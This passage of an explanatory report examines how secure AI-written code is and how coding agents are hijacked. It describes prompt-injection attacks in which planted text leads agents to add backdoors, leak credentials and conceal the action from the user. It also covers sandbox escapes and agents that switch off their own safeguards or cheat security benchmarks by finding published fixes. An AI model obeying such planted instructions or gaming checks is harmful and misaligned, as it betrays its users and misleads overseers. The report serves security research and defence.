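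If this is right, the newest models improved on cross-site scripting by much more than three points. Suppose the July figure of 15.4% covered 100 models and October added 18 new ones. To lift the combined average to 18%, the new models must have averaged about 32%:

$$\frac{118 \times 18 - 100 \times 15.4}{18} \approx 32$$

Veracode hasn't published its weighting, so the 32% is only an estimate. But a gain of that size would be hard to reconcile with the company's July report, which called cross-site scripting and log injection an architectural limitation that more training data wouldn't solve. By October, Veracode said the gains were concentrated in the easiest class of flaw, although cross-site scripting was the only one of the four that had clearly improved. Vonk's simpler explanation is that modern web frameworks neutralise users' text by default, so a model trained on enough recent code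 picks the safe function without tracing the data. Log injection has no equivalent safe function, and its pass rate is still about 12.6%.

The top score hardly changed in a year. Veracode (2025) reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini, and Veracode (2026) reported 73% on the same benchmark for the best models of October 2026. The difference is less than one task, which is worth 1.25 points. Veracode (2026) nevertheless advertised the 73% as a record that broke a previous high of 68%.

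### Code that works and is also safe

A study by Ilya Kabanov, of the publication The Weather Report, tested whether AI-written code was both working and secure. Checkmarx, which sells application security tools, paid for the study but says it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, Kabanov gave 200 tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was meant to expose.

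Kabanov took the tasks, and the methods for judging the results, from two existing benchmarks. CyberSecEval tests short pieces of code. SusVibes has the model work in a real open-source project where a vulnerability once occurred, which is closer to how people use coding agents. Every SusVibes task comes from a place where human programmers had already made a mistake, so the test is harder than average, and a high failure rate on it doesn't show that models are worse than people.

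Some of the vulnerabilities were public before the models were trained, but the models still reproduced them. In several answers that Kabanov audited, the model's planning notes included the right defence but its code left it out. Lagonsin also reports that, on one of the tests, the model with the most correct code ranked last of the four for security.

### Ordinary requests at scale

Kabanov's and Veracode's tasks each targeted a known flaw in a fairly narrow setting. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026) covers a much wider range of requests. Flood is a consultant at IOActive, which sells security services, and wrote up the company's test of 730 prompts. Each prompt resembles a message a developer might type on a normal day, and none contains security terms. The prompts span 27 languages, counting configuration formats such as YAML.

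IOActive sent the prompts to 27 setups, most of them models without any surrounding tools. The rest were coding apps such as Claude Code and Cursor. A set of 72 automatic detectors, all using static analysis, gave each answer one of three scores:

- 2 for adequate protection
- 1 for protection that was incomplete or that an attacker could bypass
- 0 for an exploitable flaw with no meaningful protection

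Of the 19,710 answers, 31.6% scored 0 and 52.6% scored 2. The insecurity rate is therefore 31.6% if partial protection counts as secure and 47.4% if it doesn't.

The report's figures are inconsistent. It gives the share of fully vulnerable answers as 31.6% in one place and 34.3% in another, and the counts in its ranking of models add up to 34.3%. It also gives the average score as 58.1%, 58.9% and 59.8% in different places. These discrepancies are too small to change the overall findings, but they are a reason for caution when comparing two models a point apart.

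What the detectors counted as a flaw matters more. The worst category was missing rate limiting, where the code put no cap on how many requests a visitor could send, and 98.8% of 81 answers failed. Many companies enforce such a cap on a separate server, so code without one may be safe where it ends up running. Insecure authentication, found in 96.3% of 108 answers, is more clearly a flaw. Configuration files for containers, the sealed packages in which companies run much of their software, failed 70.2% of the time. No answers failed on some types of memory error.

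Surprisingly, some older and smaller models also outscored newer ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from the early days of ChatGPT, scored 57.2%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 55.9%. StarCoder2, a small open model, scored 62.8% and beat GPT-5.4. Flood suggests that training data and prompting affect security far more than a model's size. Alternatively, weaker models may have written simpler programs with fewer places for a detector to find a flaw. IOActive scored programs on the absence of flaws without checking whether they worked, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

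IOActive also ran a set of prompts five times on each of 20 models, with the randomness of the answers turned up. Average scores stayed fairly stable, but 13.8% of individual tests got full marks on some runs and zero on others, so a developer could ask the same question twice and get one safe program and one vulnerable one.

### An academic comparison

Some tests by university researchers, who don't sell scanners, also use prompts that invite flaws. In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), Morkonda, Selim and Assal of Carleton University in Canada compared seven tools, including GPT-4o, Claude 3, Google Gemini and Amazon CodeWhisperer. They used 81 Python prompts that other researchers had written to invite 12 common types of flaw, based on scenarios from a 2021 study of GitHub Copilot. They checked for six of the types with CodeQL and the other six with GPT-4o, so GPT-4o graded some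 of its own code.

The vast majority of the programs from all seven tools contained at least one flaw of critical or high severity. That severity largely reflects the choice of prompts, so the result is not clearly worse than Veracode's 44%. Morkonda and colleagues rated each type of flaw rather than each instance, and 75 of the 81 prompts target types that they rated critical or high. A failure on one of those prompts would almost always count as severe, even in a toy program. The tools are from the 2024 generation, so the results describe products that most developers have since replaced.

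Few of these studies give people the same tasks, so it is hard to know what a good score would be. Morkonda and colleagues summarise three earlier studies that made some comparison with human work. In one, developers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code than those without one. Another found no significant difference, although its tasks covered only low-level programming in C. The third found that models and people performed about equally well overall.

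### Code from real conversations

Tasks written for a study may not resemble what people ask for in practice. Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *WildCode Revisited* by collecting code from WildChat, a public archive of real ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They found code in 82,843 conversations, about three quarters of which used GPT-3.5 and the rest GPT-4. Python was the most common language.

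They searched the code in six languages with OpenGrep, a free static analysis tool, using 648 rules that look for insecure patterns. For each type of flaw, they counted only code in which it could have occurred:

| Type of flaw | Code that they counted | Share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak hashing or encryption | Code that uses hash functions | 20.61% |
| Risky memory functions | C and C++ programs | 14.85% |
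| SQL injection | Code that queries a database | 3.93% |
| Weak random numbers | Code that generates random numbers | 0.47% |

WildCode's rates are mostly far lower than those from purpose-built tasks, even though its models are much older. On SQL injection, its 2023 and 2024 models had a rate of 3.93%, while the models in Veracode's series failed 17% of the time. This doesn't show that GPT-3.5 wrote safer database code than its successors, because every Veracode task leaves room for the insecure solution, while many real requests don't. The detection tools also differ. Veracode's product follows data through a program, while OpenGrep's rules match patterns in the text, and only seven of its 42 rules for SQL injection ever found anything. For cryptography, WildCode's rate of 20.61% is higher than Veracode's 13%.

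Some of the code WildCode flagged is probably harmless. Most of the flagged C and C++ programs used a standard function for reading typed input, which is dangerous only if the program doesn't limit how much it reads. Nobody is likely to attack such a program if a student runs it once on a laptop. But Khanmohammadi and colleagues think their figure for memory errors is an undercount, because the rules can't detect every kind.

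Even within this one paper, the rate depends on the denominator. The researchers flagged 61 conversations for SQL injection and say they examined 970, which would make the rate 6.3%, so the published 3.93% must be based on a larger denominator. Divided by all 82,843 conversations with code, the same 61 cases come to 0.07%. For Java, the researchers inspected 30 programs that rebuild objects from stored data, which is dangerous when the data comes from an untrusted source. None of the 30 had any security checks, a failure rate of 100%. In a table, the researchers divide the same 30 by 273 related pieces of Java code and get 10.99%.

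### One hundred answers, three rates

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 requests from people building online shops. In 40 of them, the program has to display customers' text on a web page, so cross-site scripting is possible. The other 60 are for tasks like adding up prices, where it isn't possible.

The model returns 80 programs that work and 20 that don't do what the user asked. The flaw appears in 28 programs, of which 24 work and four don't. The tester could now publish any of these rates:

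| Definition of the insecurity rate | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs with the flaw, out of all programs | 28 ÷ 100 | 28% |
| Programs that are broken or have the flaw, out of all programs | (20 + 24) ÷ 100 | 44% |
| Programs with the flaw, out of those where it was possible | 28 ÷ 40 | 70% |

All three are correct descriptions of the same 100 programs. The first is the most useful for finding out how many flaws are entering a company's code, and the third is better for judging how well the model handles a known danger. WildCode uses the third definition, and Veracode in effect does too, because every one of its tasks leaves room for a flaw. Kabanov's 24% to 36% is equivalent to a failure rate of 64% to 76%. That rate corresponds to the second definition, on tasks that also leave room for a flaw, which helps explain why it is so high.

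The definitions also treat broken code differently. The first counts the 16 broken programs without the flaw as secure, so a model can look safer by writing more broken code. The second counts them as failures, so if the developer fixed all 20 broken programs but none of the security flaws, the second rate would fall from 44% to 28% with no gain in security.

### Has security improved as models have improved?

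Models have become much better at writing code that works, but their security has improved only a little. The models in Kabanov's study solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. On Veracode's tasks, the average security pass rate was 55% in the first report, about 55% in the *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), and 56% that summer. The 62% from October is the first sign of a real change, and the estimate above suggests that much of the gain came from better results on cross-site scripting.

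IOActive's scores for OpenAI's models are just as flat. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 57.2%, GPT-4 57.9% and GPT-5.4 59.5%. If those scores are meaningful, OpenAI's models improved by only about two points over several generations.

Some measures can hide this lack of progress. One is the share of answers that both work and are secure, which equals the share that work multiplied by the share of working answers that are secure. Suppose an old model solves half its tasks, a new one solves 90%, and a third of each model's working answers are secure. The combined score rises from about 17% to 30%, although a working program from the new model is just as likely to be insecure. Developers who report a combined score should therefore also publish its two parts.

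Larger models write only slightly more secure code. In Veracode's July report, models with more than 100 billion parameters averaged 53% and the smallest averaged 51%. By October, according to Vonk, the gap had grown to four points. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, averaged 56% on Veracode's tasks, compared with 51% for the others. But in Kabanov's study, telling a model to reason harder didn't improve security and halved the number of working solutions.

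The software around a model may matter more than the model. In IOActive's tests, GPT-5.4 scored 78.7% inside OpenAI's Codex app, about 19 points more than without it. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 7.5 points from Claude Code. Veracode's report acknowledges that it tests models without such tools, so its rates may overstate the risk for people who use a good coding agent. But that conclusion depends heavily on IOActive's detectors, and the Codex result is so far above all the others that someone should repeat the test before relying on it.

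Progress on invented software packages is also uneven. Models sometimes write code that imports a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker who publishes malware under that name can infect anyone who runs the code. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that 14.4% of the distinct Python packages in the old ChatGPT code were invented. When they gave five newer models the prompts that had led to vulnerable code, about 11.7% of the Python packages were invented. For JavaScript, the share rose from 3.5% to about 6.5%. The two sets of prompts differ, so the comparison is only weak evidence for either language, though the researchers read the results as an improvement.

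### Does it help to ask for secure code?

A short request for secure code helps slightly. In Kabanov's study, telling the model to follow security best practice raised the share of answers that were both working and secure by one to eight percentage points on tasks set in real projects. The request is worth including because it takes little effort, but it leaves most of the flaws in place.

IOActive compared six levels of instruction, from no mention of security, through a plain "write secure code", to detailed principles, examples of good and bad code, and finally an order to review and fix the answer. The effect depended on who made the model, although Flood had expected each level to help a little more than the last. Anthropic's models gained 5.4 to 6.8 points and OpenAI's gained 0.2 to 1.2, while four of the five locally run models got worse, by up to 6.7 points. On average, the examples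 of good and bad code helped most, adding 1.5 points, and the order to review eliminated that gain. Long instructions may distract small models from the task.

Kabanov got better results by making security a separate step. When the model first had to write a threat model, listing who might attack the program and how, 43–49% of the answers were both working and secure. Adding a security review after the code was written raised this to 47–56%. Lagonsin reports that these extra checks took four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone, and that about half of the tasks still ended in insecure code.

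The two studies tested different kinds of review, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether reviews help. IOActive put the instruction to review in the same prompt as the coding request, while Kabanov made the review a separate step. The models he tested could often identify the right defence when he asked them directly, which may explain why a step devoted only to review catches flaws that the same model has just written.

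All of these methods require the user to think of security. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that people in real conversations rarely asked about the security of the code they requested, so the default rate is the relevant one for users who don't ask.

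## Can hidden instructions take over a coding agent?

Prompt injection can make a coding agent act against its user even if the agent never writes insecure code. Researchers have done this to many of the best-known coding agents in tests, and vendors have confirmed several of the flaws by patching them.

### Why an agent obeys a file

A language model has no firm separation between content and commands. The user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the contents of every file the agent opens all reach the model as one long sequence of text. If a file contains the words "delete everything", a text editor will only display them, but a coding agent may treat them as a command. Developers label the parts of the text and train the model to give the user's words priority, but the training only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in a file.

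The problem is harder in programming because users want the agent to follow some of the text it finds, such as the installation steps in a project's README file or the change requested in a bug report. An attacker's instruction can look much like either.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, calls these attacks agent hijacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes possible goals of an attacker, such as stealing the user's private data and running malware.

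The harm grows with the agent's permissions. An agent that can only read files might give the user a misleading summary. One that can edit them might add a backdoor to the program, and one that can run commands can do nearly anything the developer could do on the same computer. In 2026 Wiz, a cloud security company, found a flaw in Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. SecurityWeek reported that developers who were logged in to cloud services were particularly exposed, because an attacker could capture their active sessions and reach their companies' cloud systems.

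### The DeepSeek evaluation

The most quoted hijacking result from CAISI, part of the standards institute NIST, is about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. NIST published the official summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, in September 2025. The evaluation covered three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away users' login details.

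That average covers quite different results on individual tasks. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, about nine times the 4% rate for the US models. For phishing emails, Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives 48% of hijack attempts for V3.1 and none for the leading US model, so there is no meaningful ratio. In its earlier advice on hijacking tests, CAISI recommended looking at each task as well as the average, and trying each attack more than once.

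These were also general tests of agents. The harms NIST lists could affect anyone with an email account, and the 12-fold figure may not hold for coding agents.

CAISI sells nothing, but its evaluation had a political purpose. The US government's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". This doesn't make the rates wrong, but it is a good reason to look for an independent test. CAISI also ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines, and a hosted version with extra filters might do better. Ticong writes that all the models ran this way, but that can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, because their developers don't release them for download.

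### A contest with coding agents

A large public contest that tested coding agents separately provides a partial cross-check. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the contest, in which 464 participants attacked 13 models. Gray Swan, which runs the contest platform, led the work. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it, and staff from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and CAISI co-wrote the paper.

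The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, 15 of them for coding agents. In each, the agent was partway through an ordinary task, and the participant could insert text in one place that an attacker might control, such as a code comment, a configuration file or the description of a proposed change. To succeed, the attack had to make the agent take a specific harmful action, such as adding a backdoor while fixing a bug. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final message also had to give the user no hint of that action.

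Participants succeeded against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. By type of agent, the rates were:

| Type of agent | Scenarios | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses tools such as email or shopping services | 18 | 4.82% |
| Operates a screen with mouse and keyboard | 8 | 3.13% |
| Works on code | 15 | 2.51% |

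Coding agents may have done best because the organisers built the coding scenarios from real coding sessions, which Dziemian and colleagues suggest look more like the material developers use in safety training. If so, the lower rate may reflect familiarity with the format more than a general resistance to attack.

The contest only partly supports CAISI's finding. Participants broke DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario where they could test it, but broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37. However, the most vulnerable model overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is American. CAISI had tested no Google models, so its "12 times" figure compares DeepSeek with certain OpenAI and Anthropic models and may not apply to US models in general.

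Anthropic helped design the scenarios, which could have helped its models, but OpenAI, Amazon and Meta also helped design them. Favouritism by the attackers is unlikely to explain the result, because the organisers hid the models' names from participants and most models drew a similar number of attackers.

The 0.5% is the share of all attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.5, not the chance that a good attack works. Most attempts failed, and a real attacker would discard those. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had originally worked on, at least half worked again. The few attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. An attacker can refine one such attack in private and then plant it where thousands of agents will read it.

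The success rate here also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack and look at the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Across all models, the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

Real attackers would have a harder time in some ways. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action to aim for, and most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen in real use.

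### Tests of 2026 models

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model released in June 2026, contains CAISI's newest hijacking results. The agency placed attacks in the emails, calendar events and documents of a simulated office, and gave the attacker four possible goals. For each model, it tried 31 publicly known attacks in a trial run, then used the most effective ones in the real test.

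None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, a striking change from the DeepSeek results. Because developers can train their models to resist public attacks, CAISI also used an automated system to search for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of the search than the other open-weight models (those that anyone can download), but fewer than the closed US models. CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. That caution is sensible because the automated search covered a single goal and a single place to hide the attack.

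Some of the remaining gap may come from safeguards around the models. CAISI tested the US models with these safeguards on, as the public gets them, but downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers.

For coding agents in particular, public figures for the latest models are scarce. Gray Swan has repeated its contest several times, most recently in August 2026 on a new model from the developer Reflection, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan has also started a three-week bug bounty, co-sponsored by Reflection, for attacks on finished agent products. The bounty should help because some of the most serious failures so far have come from the software around the model.

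### Three patched flaws

Flaws in finished products get CVE numbers, which makes them easier to trace than most red-team findings. These three allowed hidden instructions to do serious damage:

| Flaw | Product | Who reported it | Severity, out of 10 | When the vendor fixed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-54135 | Cursor | Aim Labs | 8.6 | July 2025 |
| CVE-2025-53773 | GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio | Johann Rehberger and three others | 7.8 | August 2025 |
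| CVE-2026-50549 | Cursor | Cato Networks and Wiz | 9.8 | April 2026 |

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. Aim Labs, part of a company that sells AI security, told Cursor about the first flaw on 7 July 2025. A message that the agent read in a chat service could lead it to run an attacker's commands with the developer's privileges. According to SC Media, this worked even if the developer rejected the agent's proposed edit. Aim Labs' *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) reports that Cursor acknowledged the flaw. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Fixed Flaw Allowing Attackers to Run Commands* (2025) reports that the fix came out on 29 July.

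Cursor's advisory, which SecurityWeek quotes, treats the missing approval step as the flaw and prompt injection as a separate problem that an attacker would combine with it. The patch blocked one way of doing damage but didn't make the model any better at ignoring hidden instructions.

Rehberger reports in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* that the Copilot flaw could have given an attacker full control of a developer's machine. He traced it to a general weakness of agents that can change their own security settings. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, issued the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-32853* (2025) credits Rehberger and three others, and lists Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14.12 as the first without the flaw.

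Cato Networks (2026), which sells network security, found the 2026 Cursor flaw and a second one in the editor's sandbox, the sealed area meant to contain the agent's commands. An attacker could break out of the sandbox and take over the whole computer. Anti-Abuse reports that Cato told Cursor on 19 February and that Cursor rejected the report four days later as outside its threat model, the list of dangers a vendor commits to protecting against. Cato objected, and Cursor reopened the case.

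On 27 February, Wiz separately reported a flaw to Cursor, which later listed it under the same CVE number. Two teams had therefore found the same weakness within weeks of each other, which is stronger evidence than most red-team findings have. Cursor shipped the fix on 2 April, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026), but the CVE number did not follow until 5 June. During those two months, users who put off updating may not have known that they were exposed to a critical flaw.

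### Why this is easier to prove than a jailbreak

To verify a hijacking, a tester picks an action that the user never asked for and checks whether the agent took it. For instance, the tester can plant a dummy password and see whether it leaves the machine. In 39 of the contest's 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, while the other two were scored entirely by a language model. Verifying a jailbreak requires more judgment, because someone has to decide whether a piece of text is harmful and whether it tells an attacker anything new.

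Vendors can repeat the test if they have the affected version and the researcher's files. In July 2026, the firm Manifold Security sent Cursor a test repository and a screen recording of another flaw. Cursor changed the product three days later, according to *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026).

The victim may still notice nothing, even though the agent's log records its actions. These logs are long, and Dziemian and colleagues point out that users tend to read only the final message.

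A CVE number also doesn't show how often an attack would work or whether anyone has used it. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's ratings for the Copilot flaw, which list the report as confirmed and the flaw as not exploited. MITRE's *CVE-2026-50549* includes a June 2026 assessment that found no exploitation. The severity score of 9.8 describes how much damage an attack could do and how easily, so it can't be compared with an attack success rate.

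The trace shows that the agent acted, but it can't establish whether the user had authorised the action. Most disputes between vendors and researchers are about that authorisation.

### Did the user agree to it?

Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes how a malicious project could include a file that looked like ordinary settings but pointed to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. If the agent edited the disguised file, the attacker could gain lasting remote access. Wiz found some version of this flaw in six tools. Wiz sells a product that detects such attacks, and Google, which makes one of the six tools, agreed in 2025 to buy Wiz.

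Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed their tools. According to *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026), Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but not released a fix by the time Wiz published in July 2026. Anthropic rejected the report on Claude Code, arguing that the user had agreed twice, first by confirming that they trusted the folder and then by approving the edit.

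The first part of that argument is reasonable. A developer who downloads a stranger's project and runs its installer gives the stranger much the same power, even without AI. The user could also have found the disguised file by inspecting the folder closely, so the claim that nobody could have known is too strong.

But few people inspect every file before opening a project, and many would ask the agent to do it for them. Inspection may also miss the danger. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covers a demonstration against Claude Code by Mozilla's 0DIN security team, which used a repository that looked clean. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) lists CVE-2026-12957 as a flaw in Amazon's coding assistant, even though it works only if the user has agreed to trust the project.

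Anthropic's argument is much weaker for the second consent. According to Wiz, Claude Code's permission prompt named the harmless-looking settings file, even though the real target had already appeared in the model's reasoning. A user who clicked "yes" had agreed to a different edit from the one the tool made. The tool could easily have shown the real location, while the user had no reason to suspect that the name was false.

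The vendors of some of the other tools couldn't have made this argument, because Amazon Q and Windsurf changed the file before the user could respond, and Augment never showed an approval prompt.

The facts about Claude Code are in dispute. On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that a warning about such files had been in the product since version 2.1.32, released on 5 February, nine days before Wiz reported the problem. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, and Anthropic's first reply, as Wiz quotes it, didn't mention a warning and relied entirely on the user's consent. Perhaps the warning didn't appear in the situation Wiz tested, or one side has the version wrong. Anyone with a copy of 2.1.42 and Wiz's test project could find out.

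Asking for consent doesn't protect users if the code runs before they are asked. Manifold complained in July 2026 that starting Cursor's command-line agent in a certain mode could run a command from the project before Cursor asked the user about trust. The command could run without a hidden instruction influencing the model, so a more robust model wouldn't have helped.

After changing the product, Cursor closed the report as "informative", meaning that it saw no security impact. According to Manifold, Cursor's reasons were that the user had to open an attacker's project and that Manifold hadn't shown a way around the trust check. The first reason would also rule out CVE-2025-64109, a similar flaw that Cursor accepted in 2025 with a severity of 8.8. The second is irrelevant because the attack happens before the tool asks whether the user trusts the project. Manifold also says that current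 versions still run the command outside the sandbox, even when the user has switched the sandbox on.

In September, Manifold showed that opening a project could run an attacker's code in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and other agents, again before the user was asked whether to trust the project. The blogger paddo notes in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (2026) that Microsoft had closed the same kind of hole in its VS Code editor in 2021. Another company, Sonar, had found the flaw in Claude Code in April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it, but it returned in June. Vendors marked five of Manifold's eight reports as duplicates, which suggests that others had already found the same problems.

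Vendors differ on which flaws should get a CVE, so the number of CVEs is a poor measure of which tool is safest. Counting them would penalise Amazon for being more open, because it assigned a CVE to a flaw that required the user's trust, while Cursor closed a report about one that didn't.

Malicious web pages can exploit the newest flaws without relying on a project folder. *AI Coding Assistants' Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) describes pages that exploit the browsers inside five coding tools, including Cursor, Codex and Claude Desktop. Such a page could steal credentials, read local files and even get an agent to switch off its own safeguards, none of which users agree to when they trust their own project folder.

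## Who decides that an output is harmful or vulnerable?

A program can check whether a hijacked agent sent out a dummy password, but it is harder to decide whether code is vulnerable or a response is harmful. Researchers use static analysis, exploit tests, language models and human reviewers to decide, and the verdicts can differ widely. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) used several of these judges on the same set of AI-written programs. The static analysis tool CodeQL rated 66% of the programs secure, while GPT-4o rated 7% secure.

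### Static analysis

Static analysis tools check code against a library of rules. The simplest rules match the names of risky functions. Others trace data through the program, from where a user's text enters to where it could do damage.

Both types of rule can be wrong. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that unpacks a visitor's login token with a Python function that can run commands hidden in the data. CodeQL reported no flaws because it lost track of the data inside the program's error-handling block. Bandit, a free scanner for Python, and GPT-4o both flagged the program. Bandit didn't need to track the data because its rule flags any use of the function, so it would also flag a harmless program that only unpacks files it saved earlier.

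Static analysis takes little effort because a company or an open-source project maintains the rules, and anyone can apply them to new tasks. But von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOBAXBUILDER*, point out that many of the tools are paid services that change constantly, so the same code could get a different score next year. Static analysis also can't show whether the program works.

### Exploit tests and BaxBench

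The main example of exploit testing is BaxBench, a benchmark from 2025 that works as follows:

1. The model receives a description of a small web service, a formal list of the requests it must answer, and the programming framework to use. There are 28 services and 14 frameworks, which makes 392 tasks.
2. The model writes the whole application, and the testers start it in a sealed container.
3. Functional tests send ordinary requests. For a login service, they register two users and then log them in.
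4. Ready-made attacks, which security experts wrote in advance, send malicious requests to the same application.

An attack counts only if it has an observable effect. For example, the tester can put a random string in a file that visitors shouldn't be able to reach. If the application returns that string, the flaw is real. Other tests inspect the application's stored data, for example to see whether passwords were saved as plain text. The attacks only need a running service to send requests to, so the same ones work on applications written in any programming language.

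An application is "correct" if it passes the functional tests, and "correct and secure" if no attack then succeeds. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, gives the public leaderboard's scores for Claude Opus 4.5 as of 4 October 2026. The last column divides the second score by the first:

| Security advice in the prompt | Correct | Correct and secure | Secure share of correct applications |
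| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.2% | 56.1% | 65% |
| A general reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% | 78% |
| Warnings about the exact flaws tested | 80.9% | 68.6% | 85% |

When the prompt gave no advice, about a third of the working applications had a flaw that an attack could exploit. BaxBench calls the third prompt unrealistic, because a developer would have to anticipate every flaw, but includes it to estimate the most that better prompting could achieve. Even with that prompt, about 15% of the working applications were insecure.

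Opus 4.5 is now several versions old. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft Research, report in *SecureVibe* that applications by a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed the functional tests in 57.9% of tasks, averaged over three runs. This doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol programs worse than Opus 4.5, because the team ran GPT-5.6 Sol as an agent inside a simple open-source tool, while the leaderboard asks for the whole application in a single response. The difference in setup probably explains part of the gap, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a general test of fixing real software.

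### What exploit tests get wrong

A successful attack is strong evidence of a flaw, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the code is secure. BaxBench, for example, has one to four security tests per service and covers 13 types of flaw in total.

Von Arx and colleagues measured how much this leaves out by having GPT-5 write new attacks for the same 28 services. To test each attack, GPT-5 took a sample application and made a second version with the flaw added or removed, without seeing the attack's code. The team kept the attack only if it worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the other. Four of the five researchers also worked on BaxBench, and one is at Snyk, which sells security tools. EU and Swiss public money paid for the work.

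The new attacks marked more than twice as many applications insecure as the original ones. But of the 2,227 working applications, they missed 164 insecure ones that the original attacks had caught, mostly because they didn't check for passwords stored as plain text. Neither set of attacks is complete, so the 65% in the table above is probably too high.

A test can also find one flaw and leave others unreported. In AutoBaxBench, the benchmark introduced in *AUTOBAXBUILDER*, each attack can check for several types of flaw but reports only the first one it finds. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) split these attacks so that each checked for a single type. Without that change, its counts for some types of flaw would have been too low.

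Von Arx and colleagues found false alarms when they checked exploit tests, although they write that such tests produce none. They read all 71 new security tests and found one unsound. Tests that try to exhaust a server's resources were often spurious in both the old and the new set, because the specification never stated how much traffic the service had to handle, so they left this type of flaw out of their main results. They also found two faulty functional tests in BaxBench and two ambiguous service descriptions.

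Functional tests can penalise careful code. BaxBench's login test registers users with a five-character password, so an application that requires at least eight characters fails. Farinha ran into this problem when he gave Opus 4.5 a list of security requirements before it wrote the code. The requirements came from an open-source manual and software that he designed, so he had an interest in the result.

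With the requirements, 21 of the 28 applications worked, compared with 26 without them. Of the six that newly failed, four were stricter than the task demanded and two had programming errors. Among the working applications, the share that withstood every attack rose from 65% to 86%, but the number that both worked and were secure rose only from 17 to 18. Depending on the measure, the same run therefore shows a gain of 21 percentage points or almost none. Farinha reports both measures and acknowledges that the combined score didn't improve significantly.

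An agent can also pass by recalling or finding the answer. Compagna (2026), in *Recall not reasoning how AI coding agents cheat security benchmarks*, reports that some agents tested by the security vendor Endor Labs recalled published fixes or found material left in their workspace. Wang and colleagues saw agents search online for the original fixes to SusVibes tasks, and had to forbid it. The risk is lower with BaxBench because its services don't come from existing projects and its makers never published model solutions.

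Most of the effort in exploit testing goes into writing the attacks. Von Arx and colleagues estimate that a person needs about three hours to build the tests for one service. When GPT-5 did most of the work, a person spent only 15 minutes checking, and model fees were less than $4. Running the finished tests is cheap. Farinha's main BaxBench run covered 84 applications and cost $32.97, or about 39 cents each.

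### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that reads an output, sometimes along with the request and the program's logs, and gives a verdict according to written instructions. It can assess things that the other automatic methods can't, such as whether a plain-English explanation would help an attacker. It is also much cheaper than a human expert, and nobody has to write new attacks for each task.

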